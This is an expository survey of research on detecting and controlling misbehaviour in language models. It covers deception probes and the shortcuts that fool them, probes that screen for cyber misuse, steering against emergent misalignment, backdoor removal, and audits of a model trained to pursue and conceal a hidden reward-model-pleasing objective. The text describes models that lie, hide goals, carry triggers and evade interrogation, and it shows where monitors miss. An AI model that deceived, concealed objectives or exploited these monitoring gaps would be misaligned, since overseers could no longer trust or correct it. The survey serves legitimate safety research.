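Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected the threshold, the share of deceptive replies caught on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

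Even at the higher detection rate, most alarms would be false if deception is rare. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, a probe with a 73.2% detection rate would catch about 73 of the 100 deceptive replies among 100,000 and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Cooney and colleagues then tested this probe and others on 31 open models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, that they prompted to lie about trivia. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies. Chance is 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median score of 0.84, and scores tended to be higher on more capable models.

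The results were much worse on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something. One of these models treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The denial is a lie only if the model really has the belief, so the researchers looked for signs of it in other tasks. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model used the feminine form, "je suis allée". The median for the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the 13 models. The median for a new probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

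A language model that read the chain of thought, the reasoning these models write before they answer, scored 0.82. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying requires another way to detect the lie. The test cases will therefore always be lies that at least one method can already detect.

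### What the probes respond to

Staged lies usually differ from honest replies in ways other than honesty. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history had a perfect AUC on lies about geography and science. But all the lies came from prompts that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest replies came from short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to detect the game prompt rather than the lie.

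*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) checks eight earlier probes for such shortcuts. In one test, the instruction is to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes did worse than chance at telling true answers from false ones, because their scores mostly tracked whether the reply followed instructions. The exception seems to have done well only because its scores were generally inverted.

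The main dataset of von Klinski and colleagues has 8,916 replies from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes initially had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false reply came with a character prompt and every true one with a standard prompt, so a probe could tell them apart by the prompt alone. When the researchers put both kinds of reply after the same character prompt, the AUC of one version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and that of another fell from 0.94 to 0.82.

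To fix this, they added training questions with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer, included both the right and the wrong reply, and labelled each reply by whether it was true. A simple linear probe trained on this data scored 0.98 in both versions of the character test. There are probably more shortcuts. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their shortcut tests but scored only 0.17 when the character prompt was the same for both replies.

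Deception may also be too varied for one probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. A single general-purpose probe improved AUC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception, after seeing the results, improved it by 0.108.

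### The strongest results so far

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better scores in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood that the transcript exposes. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer on purpose and then replies "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Labeling the transcripts this way doesn't require finding out what a particular model believes. Their larger probes also combine six layers and many tokens, so they are no longer linear classifiers at a single site.

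In one test, AI agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to also complete a harmful one. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score when the reply was "No" with its score when the reply was "Yes". The best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of scenarios, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions.

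The gap between the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same transcripts, was wider at a strict threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the agent had begun the secret task. The probe's performance was still improving when the training data ran out. But the deception was still staged, because the agents were following instructions to deceive.

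Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could identify from the text alone. They asked Qwen3.6-27B models, each trained to pursue and deny a hidden goal, about goals they had and goals they didn't have. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at maths. Access to the activations hardly helped in this test, since the median AUC was 0.908 and comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had been truthful gave 0.913.

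The labels can be uncertain, as they are for one of the eight models. It was trained to promote a fictional company to business customers, but not to users of the free version, and to deny having this goal. The probe caught 94% of the false denials on the business version, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the denials on the free version. Either the probe missed nearly all the lies, or the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but no set of labels can settle the question.

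### Probes in deployment

Companies already use probes, though the documented cases concern misuse by users rather than deception by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. These probes screen for requests to help with cyberattacks, and they add very little computation because they reuse activations that Gemini computes anyway.

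An ordinary linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones. It does worse on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and the other 99,900 tokens score 0, the average is 0.005. Kramár and colleagues therefore averaged over windows of ten tokens and used the highest window average. Their chosen probe also combined the tokens more flexibly, and it missed 3% of attacks in long prompts. Its false-alarm rate was 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and 1.2% on long ones. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

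The best results came from letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the rest, about 8%, to a language model. This combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

*Section 3*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic also uses probes to monitor for cyber misuse. Probes are not yet routine everywhere, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists three problems that hold back their adoption. One is that checking every token is practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

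### Does a monitor need a causal test?

There is a good case that a monitor doesn't need to detect information the model uses. It has to raise an alarm at the right times, and researchers can measure this without knowing whether the model uses the information that triggers the alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose their probes by their errors on held-out prompts. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" for lie detectors, in which a probe is one of several auditing tools and is useful even if it detects something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Von Klinski and colleagues found and fixed a serious flaw by changing the data, without intervening on the model.

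The case for a causal test is strongest when the monitor will face inputs unlike the ones used to check it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the probes at causal sites did better on such inputs, even though ordinary tests had shown no difference on two of the three tasks. Causal evidence also matters more when someone wants to draw a conclusion about the model itself. Cooney and colleagues' "strong hope" is that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G", with at least 95% confidence. A high score alone can't support such a claim. As *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out, a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 need not be identifying malicious content, and better prediction isn't evidence of a causal state.

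A causal test for deception could use a high-level causal model with two variables, the answer the network knows and whether it intends to give a false one. Copying the value of the second variable from a deceptive run into an honest run on another question should produce a false answer, and the reverse swap should restore the true one. The test would expose a probe that detects only a by-product of deception, because changing that by-product would not change the answer. The next section covers changing a network's behaviour in this way as a goal in its own right.

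But when a model is instructed to lie, a subspace that carried only that instruction would pass the same test perfectly, since copying the instruction would also make the answer false. The swap therefore can't distinguish deception from an instruction to lie. A more convincing test would use uninstructed lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues have some candidates, such as Chinese models' false answers to politically sensitive questions that the same models sometimes answer truthfully. Their probes detect these lies with an AUC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model, but the researchers didn't test whether the models use the information the probes detect.

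## Traits and backdoors: changing behaviour through a known subspace

A swap that tests an explanation can also control a model. If copying one subspace from an honest run makes a deceptive model give truthful answers, a company might want to keep that edit even if the subspace doesn't explain how the model normally produces its answers. But the edit would have to work on new prompts and leave the model's other abilities intact, and IIA doesn't measure either of these.

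### Adding, swapping and removing

The most common form of steering adds the same vector to every activation vector:

h' = h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets the strength. A swap, as in earlier sections, instead replaces the base's value along v with the source's. Removing the direction sets the value to zero:

h' = h − (v · h)v

Suppose two inputs have the values 1 and 4 along v. Adding 3v changes these to 4 and 7, and 7 may be larger than any natural input produces. Swapping in a source value of 5 sets both to 5, and removal sets both to 0. Zero isn't always neutral, because if ordinary inputs all have values near 4, removal changes them a lot.

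Removal can also be permanent. If a weight matrix W writes to the residual stream, replacing it with (I − vvᵀ)W stops it from writing anything along v.

### Concept DAS

Ordinary DAS trains its subspace to produce one correct label, which can push a model too far when used for steering. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "New York is in the country of", which a model could complete with "the U.S.", "the United States" or "America". Suppose the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the label is "the U.S.", the usual loss is 0.69, and it keeps falling as training raises that answer's probability towards 1, even though the model had no such strong preference.

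Concept DAS (CDAS) keeps the swap but changes the target. The source input contains an instruction to express the concept, and the base input doesn't. After the swap, the model's whole distribution over next tokens should match the one it has on the source input without any swap. For a response with n tokens, the positive term of the loss is

D⁺ = (1/n) Σₖ D_JS(p_swap(· | base, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ p(· | source, y₁…yₖ₋₁))

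Here y₁…yₖ₋₁ are the response's tokens so far, and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the New York example, raising the probability of "the U.S." to 0.9 and lowering the others to 0.05 each would cut the usual loss to 0.11 but increase the divergence from 0 to about 0.10.

A person names the concept by writing the instruction, so CDAS needs no feature dictionary. Bao compares the method to distilling a prompt into a vector, and reports that it steers effectively while preserving general capabilities. The comparison also suggests that CDAS is unlikely to do better than the prompt, because its target is the model's own prompted behaviour.

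Bao originally meant CDAS to locate causal variables better than DAS does, but discussions with reviewers exposed a flaw. In the multiple-choice task from the section on cities, swapping the answer order should produce one of the base prompt's letters. But CDAS takes its target from the model's predictions on the source prompt, where that letter may not be an option. Muratore and Mathis avoid this problem by having the researcher specify how the swap should rearrange the probabilities.

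Bao's scores on MIB, the benchmark that includes this task, fit this diagnosis. Each score is the mean IIA across layers in Gemma-2 2B, with the best layer's IIA in brackets.

| Variable | CDAS | DAS | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, simple questions | 89 (95) | 95 (97) | 61 (100) |
| Answer letter, science questions | 93 (97) | 88 (94) | 63 (100) |
| Answer order, simple questions | 63 (77) | 77 (93) | 44 (77) |
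| Answer order, science questions | 42 (61) | 76 (88) | 43 (74) |
| Carry in addition | 27 (31) | 31 (35) | 29 (35) |

CDAS does about as well as DAS on the letter the model outputs, but much worse on the position the model has to compute first. Bao now describes CDAS as a method for steering concepts that appear directly in the output, not for finding causal variables.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and directions compared

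If a prompt supplies the target, steering with activations may be unnecessary. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with activation steering on 500 concepts in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote example responses that express it, and the supervised methods trained on 144 examples, half of them with the concept. The steered model then answered ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept.

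Another language model gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores zero. Half of the instructions were used to choose the steering strength for each concept, and the other half to test it.

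The benchmark also measured how well most methods detect a concept in text, as an AUC. The table gives averages over the layers tested.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT (learned edits to activations) | – | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning, 2B model only | – | 0.68 |
| LoRA (small additions to the weights) | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
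| Difference between class averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled data | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Prompting's lead grew with model size. Its average score rose from about 0.71 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's fell slightly. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any other method but hardly steered the model at all. Similarly, using labelled data to choose SAE features improved detection but not steering.

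Wu and colleagues took the names of the concepts from automatic descriptions of features in an SAE dictionary. The best supervised methods steered towards those concepts better than the SAE features did. The descriptions, which Wu and colleagues say are often shallow, may be part of the reason.

Later results support that suspicion. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the SAE score on the 9B model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) labelled features with the tags that people attach to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and came close to LoRA's score but stayed below prompting. These results show that a well-chosen feature can steer a model. However, the procedure in *Steering LLMs?* keeps only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, so someone who needs a particular concept may find no good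 feature for it.

### Side effects and new prompts

AxBench's three scores leave out most of what steering could damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. Some newer methods made the model express the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but no activation method did so without a larger average side effect. The average gives eleven measures equal weight, so someone who cares mainly about mathematics might rank the methods differently. The study doesn't include CDAS.

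Yang and colleagues also trained the methods in English and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the change from the unsteered 2B model, on scales from 0 to 2. A-PSR learns a direction at every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
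|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The concept carried over to the new languages, but so did the damage, which was usually worse there. Testing only for the concept would not have revealed this.

### Countering a trait while the model trains

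Prompts have less of an advantage when training causes the unwanted behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. It might recommend self-harm to someone who asks for everyday advice.

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in work at Anthropic in 2025, are one way to prevent this. A person names a trait, such as "evil". The model answers the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, and a language model discards the answers that don't show the intended trait. The persona vector e is the difference between the average activations in the two sets, so computing it doesn't require a feature dictionary.

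Subtracting e from a finished model's activations suppresses the trait. Preventive steering instead adds αe, but only during training. To see why this can help, suppose the bad data would be easiest to fit with a value of 5 along e, while the model's own value is 0. Without steering, training changes the weights to produce the 5. If steering already supplies it, training doesn't push the weights to change that value, and it returns to 0 when the steering stops.

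Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested preventive steering on Qwen2.5-7B with four kinds of bad data. Training on bad medical answers made 19.75% of the model's replies to general questions misaligned, compared with 0.17% when preventive steering was used. Over the four datasets, steering reduced misalignment by 96.6% on average and also made the replies more coherent. On the medical data, steering with a direction did much better than the equivalent prompt, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and only reduced the figure to 9.75%.

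The side effects depended on the type of training. The model still learned to answer questions in Faroese, somewhat better than without steering. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics normally raised a 3B model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but accuracy stayed at 66% with weak preventive steering and fell to 38% with strong steering. Presumably the evil vector distorts the model's own answers, which it learns from in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results without changing activations, by mixing in 5% of carefully selected ordinary training data. This reduced misalignment by 94.3% and didn't interfere with the mathematics.

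In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) got weaker results for two other traits, sycophancy and hallucination. They trained three models on data that directly displays each trait, which raised its expression to between 89% and 100%. Even at the highest strength, preventive steering left sycophancy at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%. This was a harder test because the steering had to block behaviour shown in the training data, rather than a spillover into other topics.

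Scores on MMLU barely changed, but steering against hallucination changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, which a test of general ability would have missed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate dropped from 72.3% to 4.4%. Tang and colleagues point out that the hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, so the steering may only have counteracted that. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark and fell on another. Each result comes from a single training run.

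Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the concept during training instead of supplying it. If P projects onto the unwanted subspace, the model trains with

h' = h − Ph

in place of h. The gradient that reaches earlier layers through this point is then (I − P) times the gradient at h', which has no component in the subspace. Training therefore has no direct way to reward those layers for writing there, and the model has to learn the task by other means.

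In this case, a dictionary did help to find the concept, since people read through each model's SAE features and decided which were unwanted. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that concept ablation cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Schreiber and Goldstein instead propose stopping training earlier, since models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. Early stopping needs no access to activations, but they acknowledge that concept ablation gives a better trade-off between safety and task performance where it is available.

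The timing of the removal can matter a lot. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) identified four SAE features that were unusually active when a model showed an unwanted behaviour. Setting them to zero in the finished model left the behaviour's rate at 88%, while doing so during further fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability.

Features can be chosen without people reading descriptions of them. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared a normal model with one made misaligned by training on bad financial advice, and looked for the SAE features whose activity had changed most. They kept 20 for which steering with the feature made the normal model misbehave and steering against it improved the misaligned one. People still defined misbehaviour in the instructions to a language model that judged the answers, but they didn't have to guess which internal concept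 was responsible.

They then retrained the normal model with an extra penalty. For features that misalignment strengthens, it is

Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ(base))²

where zₖ is the feature's current activity and zₖ(base) its activity in the original model. The penalty applies only when training strengthens a feature beyond its original level, and a mirror-image term covers the features that misalignment weakens. The same 20 features worked for bad advice on six subjects. On average, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and success at the narrow task fell by 4.14%. The method had a better trade-off than preventive steering in the same tests.

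### Removing a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants through training data and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A defender who knows the trigger can name the concept and easily make examples of it. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) use such examples to find a backdoor direction b without a feature dictionary. They average the model's activations on prompts with the trigger and on prompts without it, take the difference between the two averages, and remove the part of that difference that lies along the average without the trigger.

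Removing b from the weights suppressed the backdoor but also made the model give more harmful answers, because b overlapped with directions that the model uses to refuse requests. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate a four-dimensional refusal subspace, with the columns of R as its axes, and protect it:

W' = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

The vector u is the part of b outside the refusal subspace, so moving along u can't change anything inside that subspace. Dividing by ‖u‖² makes the movement just large enough to cancel the value along b.

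A two-dimensional example shows that removing the backdoor while preserving refusal requires a larger edit. Let refusal be the direction (1, 0) and the backdoor b be (0.6, 0.8), so that u = (0, 0.8). If a layer outputs (1, 2), its value along the backdoor is 2.2. The edit changes the output to (1, −0.75), whose value is 0 along the backdoor and still 1 along refusal. This moves the output by 2.75, whereas simply removing b would move it by 2.2. The more the two directions overlap, the larger the edit has to be, and if b lay inside the refusal subspace, no such edit would exist.

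Of the defences Kim and colleagues compared, their own had the lowest average attack success rate and changed the model's ordinary output least. The success rate was 0% for backdoors that inject code. A single refusal direction wasn't enough, because most of the overlap lay outside it. The method only helps defenders who have already found the trigger.

### What steering says about the model

None of these successes shows that a model normally uses the direction that controls it. Adding a small vector αv to the activation vector changes the output scores by roughly αJv, where J is the matrix of each score's sensitivity to each entry of the activation vector. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no behavioural test can show which of them the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument formally in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language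 Models*. The residual stream may have no direction with exactly zero effect, and J changes from prompt to prompt, but many directions with very small effects would cause nearly the same problem.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They computed vectors for traits such as politeness in two ways, and the two versions had similar effects, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Two vectors pointing in partly opposite directions are unlikely to both steer strongly towards the same trait, so some of this agreement could mean that neither had much effect.

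*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It steered models with vectors meant to represent a task, then changed which label stood for which answer without changing the task. Unsteered models followed the new labels. The effect of steering didn't reverse with the labels, and part of it still favoured the old label, so the vector was pushing partly towards a word. In a Qwen model, three vectors made for other purposes worked at least as well as the right one, with effects of 0.61 to 0.67 against 0.54. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 and none of the others exceeded 0.09. It is therefore worth comparing a vector with others of equal length in each model.

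Even a set of features that controls a behaviour in both directions may not include every feature that can produce it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their model for longer, the misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty on the 20 features. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's, token by token, eliminated the misalignment, so it still depended on that layer. But it had returned by a different route, and a new search of the layer found other features that could also steer the behaviour.

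Steering with a trait vector can also repair a misaligned model only partly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original made it more honest than the original, but lowered the misaligned share to 20.8% at best, so the misalignment evidently involved more than a lack of honesty.

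Showing that a model uses a direction requires removing it under ordinary conditions and checking whether the behaviour changes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies models that give in and abandon a correct answer. It removes a candidate direction at every layer and measures the behaviour again, then repeats this in a model whose candidate direction had failed earlier checks. If removing the rejected direction also changed the behaviour, the edit would probably be disturbing the model in some general way.

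## A hidden objective: auditing when the concept is unknown

In the cases so far, someone could name the concept before the search began, such as a carry, a lie or a backdoor's trigger. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden objective may not know which concept to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem by training a model to pursue a secret objective. Four teams who knew nothing about its training then tried to find out what was wrong with it.

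### The auditing game

The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, it put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. A single objective explained all of these habits, which was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a program that rates a language model's answers during training.

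In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the target from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents that describe 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to prefer answers that act on these biases, but left five out of this stage as a test. The model also began to act on those five more often, which suggests that it had learned a general objective as well as a list of habits. In the last stage, an automated interrogator searched for questions that made the model confess, and the researchers trained the model to prefer evasive replies. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator knew the hidden objective.

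Three of the four human teams found the original model's objective. Those three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams' techniques included reading SAE features, searching the training data and prompting the model in unusual ways. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Diff Mining* that the effort took tens of researcher-hours.

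Searching the training data is powerful in this game because the documents describe the biases outright. A model's objective may never appear so plainly in real training data, and outside auditors may not have access to that data.

Questioning the model worked only occasionally. When Marks and colleagues had the original model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. When it continued a third-person description of "the assistant", 11.4% did. Both methods almost always failed on the Llama version after the concealment training.

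The SAE's contribution is harder to separate from the data's, because the SAE in the original audit was trained on the synthetic documents. For the Llama version, Sheshadri and colleagues used a public SAE that had not been trained on them. They ranked its features by activity at the start of the model's replies and examined the top 20. One was active wherever the model applied a bias, for example when it gave a country's population in brackets or recommended a film for no reason. It was also active on the documents about reward models.

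An auditor might still have overlooked this feature. In the unmodified Llama, it responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual description would hardly suggest a hidden objective. The researchers also knew the answer, and they ranked the features on prompts from the model's training. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

AI agents have since played the original game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data mattered most for winning. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic also used the game during its development.

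### What distributed alignment search would have needed

DAS could not have started the investigation. It needs four things from the auditor:

1. a named causal variable, such as "reward models like this kind of answer"
2. the variable's possible values, in this case yes and no
3. pairs of inputs in which the variable has different values
4. the output that the high-level causal model predicts after each swap

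An auditor may not know which concept matters, which inputs make the model use it, or where the model stores it. DAS helps only with finding where the concept is stored, and a person or another method must still propose the layers and token positions to search.

One of the 52 biases shows why choosing inputs is a separate problem. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to answers in Spanish that contain a colour word. An auditor who worked only in English could collect thousands of pairs without triggering this bias, and DAS has no way of suggesting a Spanish prompt.

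Choosing the wrong concept is worse, because the search can succeed. Suppose the auditor looks for a variable that is true when a recipe is for a dessert. The model probably represents this and uses it to choose ingredients, so DAS might find it with an IIA near 100%. That score would look as good as one for the hidden objective. A failed search wouldn't help much either, since it would be evidence against only that one variable.

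### Testing a suspicion

DAS becomes useful once the auditor has a suspicion. Suppose the auditor has noticed the chocolate and the film recommendations, and guesses that the model is trying to please reward models. If so, telling the model about a new reward-model bias in the prompt should also change its behavior.

The auditor could write prompts that report an invented finding about whether reward models like answers that end with a proverb. Each prompt then offers two drafts of an answer, A and B, only one of which ends with a proverb, and the model chooses which to send. A suitable pair of inputs would be:

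| Run | Reward models' view of proverbs | Draft with the proverb | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | dislike | A | B |
| Source input | like | B | B |
| Base input after the swap | like | A | A |

Both ordinary runs should give B, so a swap fails if it does nothing or copies the source's letter. Copying the reward models' view correctly gives A, but copying which draft has the proverb would also give A, because the model would then reject B. The auditor therefore also needs pairs with the proverb in the same draft in both runs, so that copying its position changes nothing. Exchanging the letters throughout produces pairs with the prediction B, and a map that just pushes the model towards A fails on these pairs.

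A high IIA on these pairs alone would not be enough to establish a hidden objective, because an ordinary helpful model might also take the finding as a hint about what makes a good answer. The auditor should run the same test on the model from before the suspicious training, and on prompts where the user asks for no proverb. It would also be worth searching for an absurd variable, such as whether the finding came out on a Tuesday, because a linear map can join unrelated directions.

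The more informative test would use the learned subspace on ordinary requests that don't mention reward models. Copying "dislike" into a request for soup should remove the chocolate from the recipe, but a recipe for brownies should keep it. If changing the same subspace also changed the decimals and film recommendations, a single motive would be a good explanation of all three behaviors. If it didn't, the model might have separate habits, or the subspace might hold something specific to proverbs.

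By this stage, however, the auditor has already guessed the objective, which was the point of the game.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Other methods can suggest what to look for. If the auditor has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, comparing the two models can show what changed without the auditor having to name it first. Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text, then translates this average into related words and uses it to steer the model. Kocher and colleagues point out that the method needs a strong signal, and it does worse when developers mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning.

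Their own method, Diff Mining, compares outputs instead of activations. For a token v after some text x, it computes

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x, fine-tuned) − ℓᵥ(x, original)

where ℓᵥ is the score (logit) that each model gives to v. Suppose the text is "For dinner we had", and fine-tuning raises the score of "rice" from 5.0 to 5.1 and that of "chocolate" from 1.0 to 2.5. The model will still usually choose "rice", so its answers look normal, but "chocolate" has the larger increase. With the recommended settings, the method lists the 100 largest increases at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, then counts which tokens appear most often.

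On the Llama version of the game, the most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. They included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and several chemical elements. Many forms of "AI" were also near the top, a clue to the common theme. The choice of text matters, since the colour words appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text, but trying another collection of texts is much easier than guessing a bias.

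A list of tokens only suggests what a model was trained to do, though. "Chocolate" could equally suggest a model trained on recipes, and Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases when they matched the tokens to it.

### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation vector v from the model under study into the oracle's prompt, at a placeholder token whose own activation is h:

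h' = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The formula gives the inserted vector the same length as h. The auditor then asks a question such as "What is the model's goal?", without having to name a variable. The training data are about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the instructions in a prompt or the text around a token.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that hint at a secret word but never write it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although its training included no activations from fine-tuned models. When given the difference between activations before and after fine-tuning, it also identified topics such as risky financial advice.

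It is often unclear what an oracle's answer is based on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. Many answers are also vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

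Natural language autoencoders describe activations without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Descriptions that lead to better reconstructions earn a higher reward. After training, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variance in activations.

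In the original auditing game, agents with this tool found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with the baseline tools. They could do this even when neither the agent nor the autoencoder had access to the data that caused it, which the original SAE audit had not shown. The descriptions contain errors, however. For a text about a dynasty, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in it, so the researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that more training improved results on every test at first but could later hurt performance on some auditing tasks.

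Auditors can also train a model to describe its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained one small addition to the weights that makes each of them describe its behaviour. With this adapter, the Llama version of the game's model described 16 of the 52 biases over 100 questions, compared with 2 without it. It never described trying to please reward models, so the adapter revealed many of the biases but not the objective behind them.

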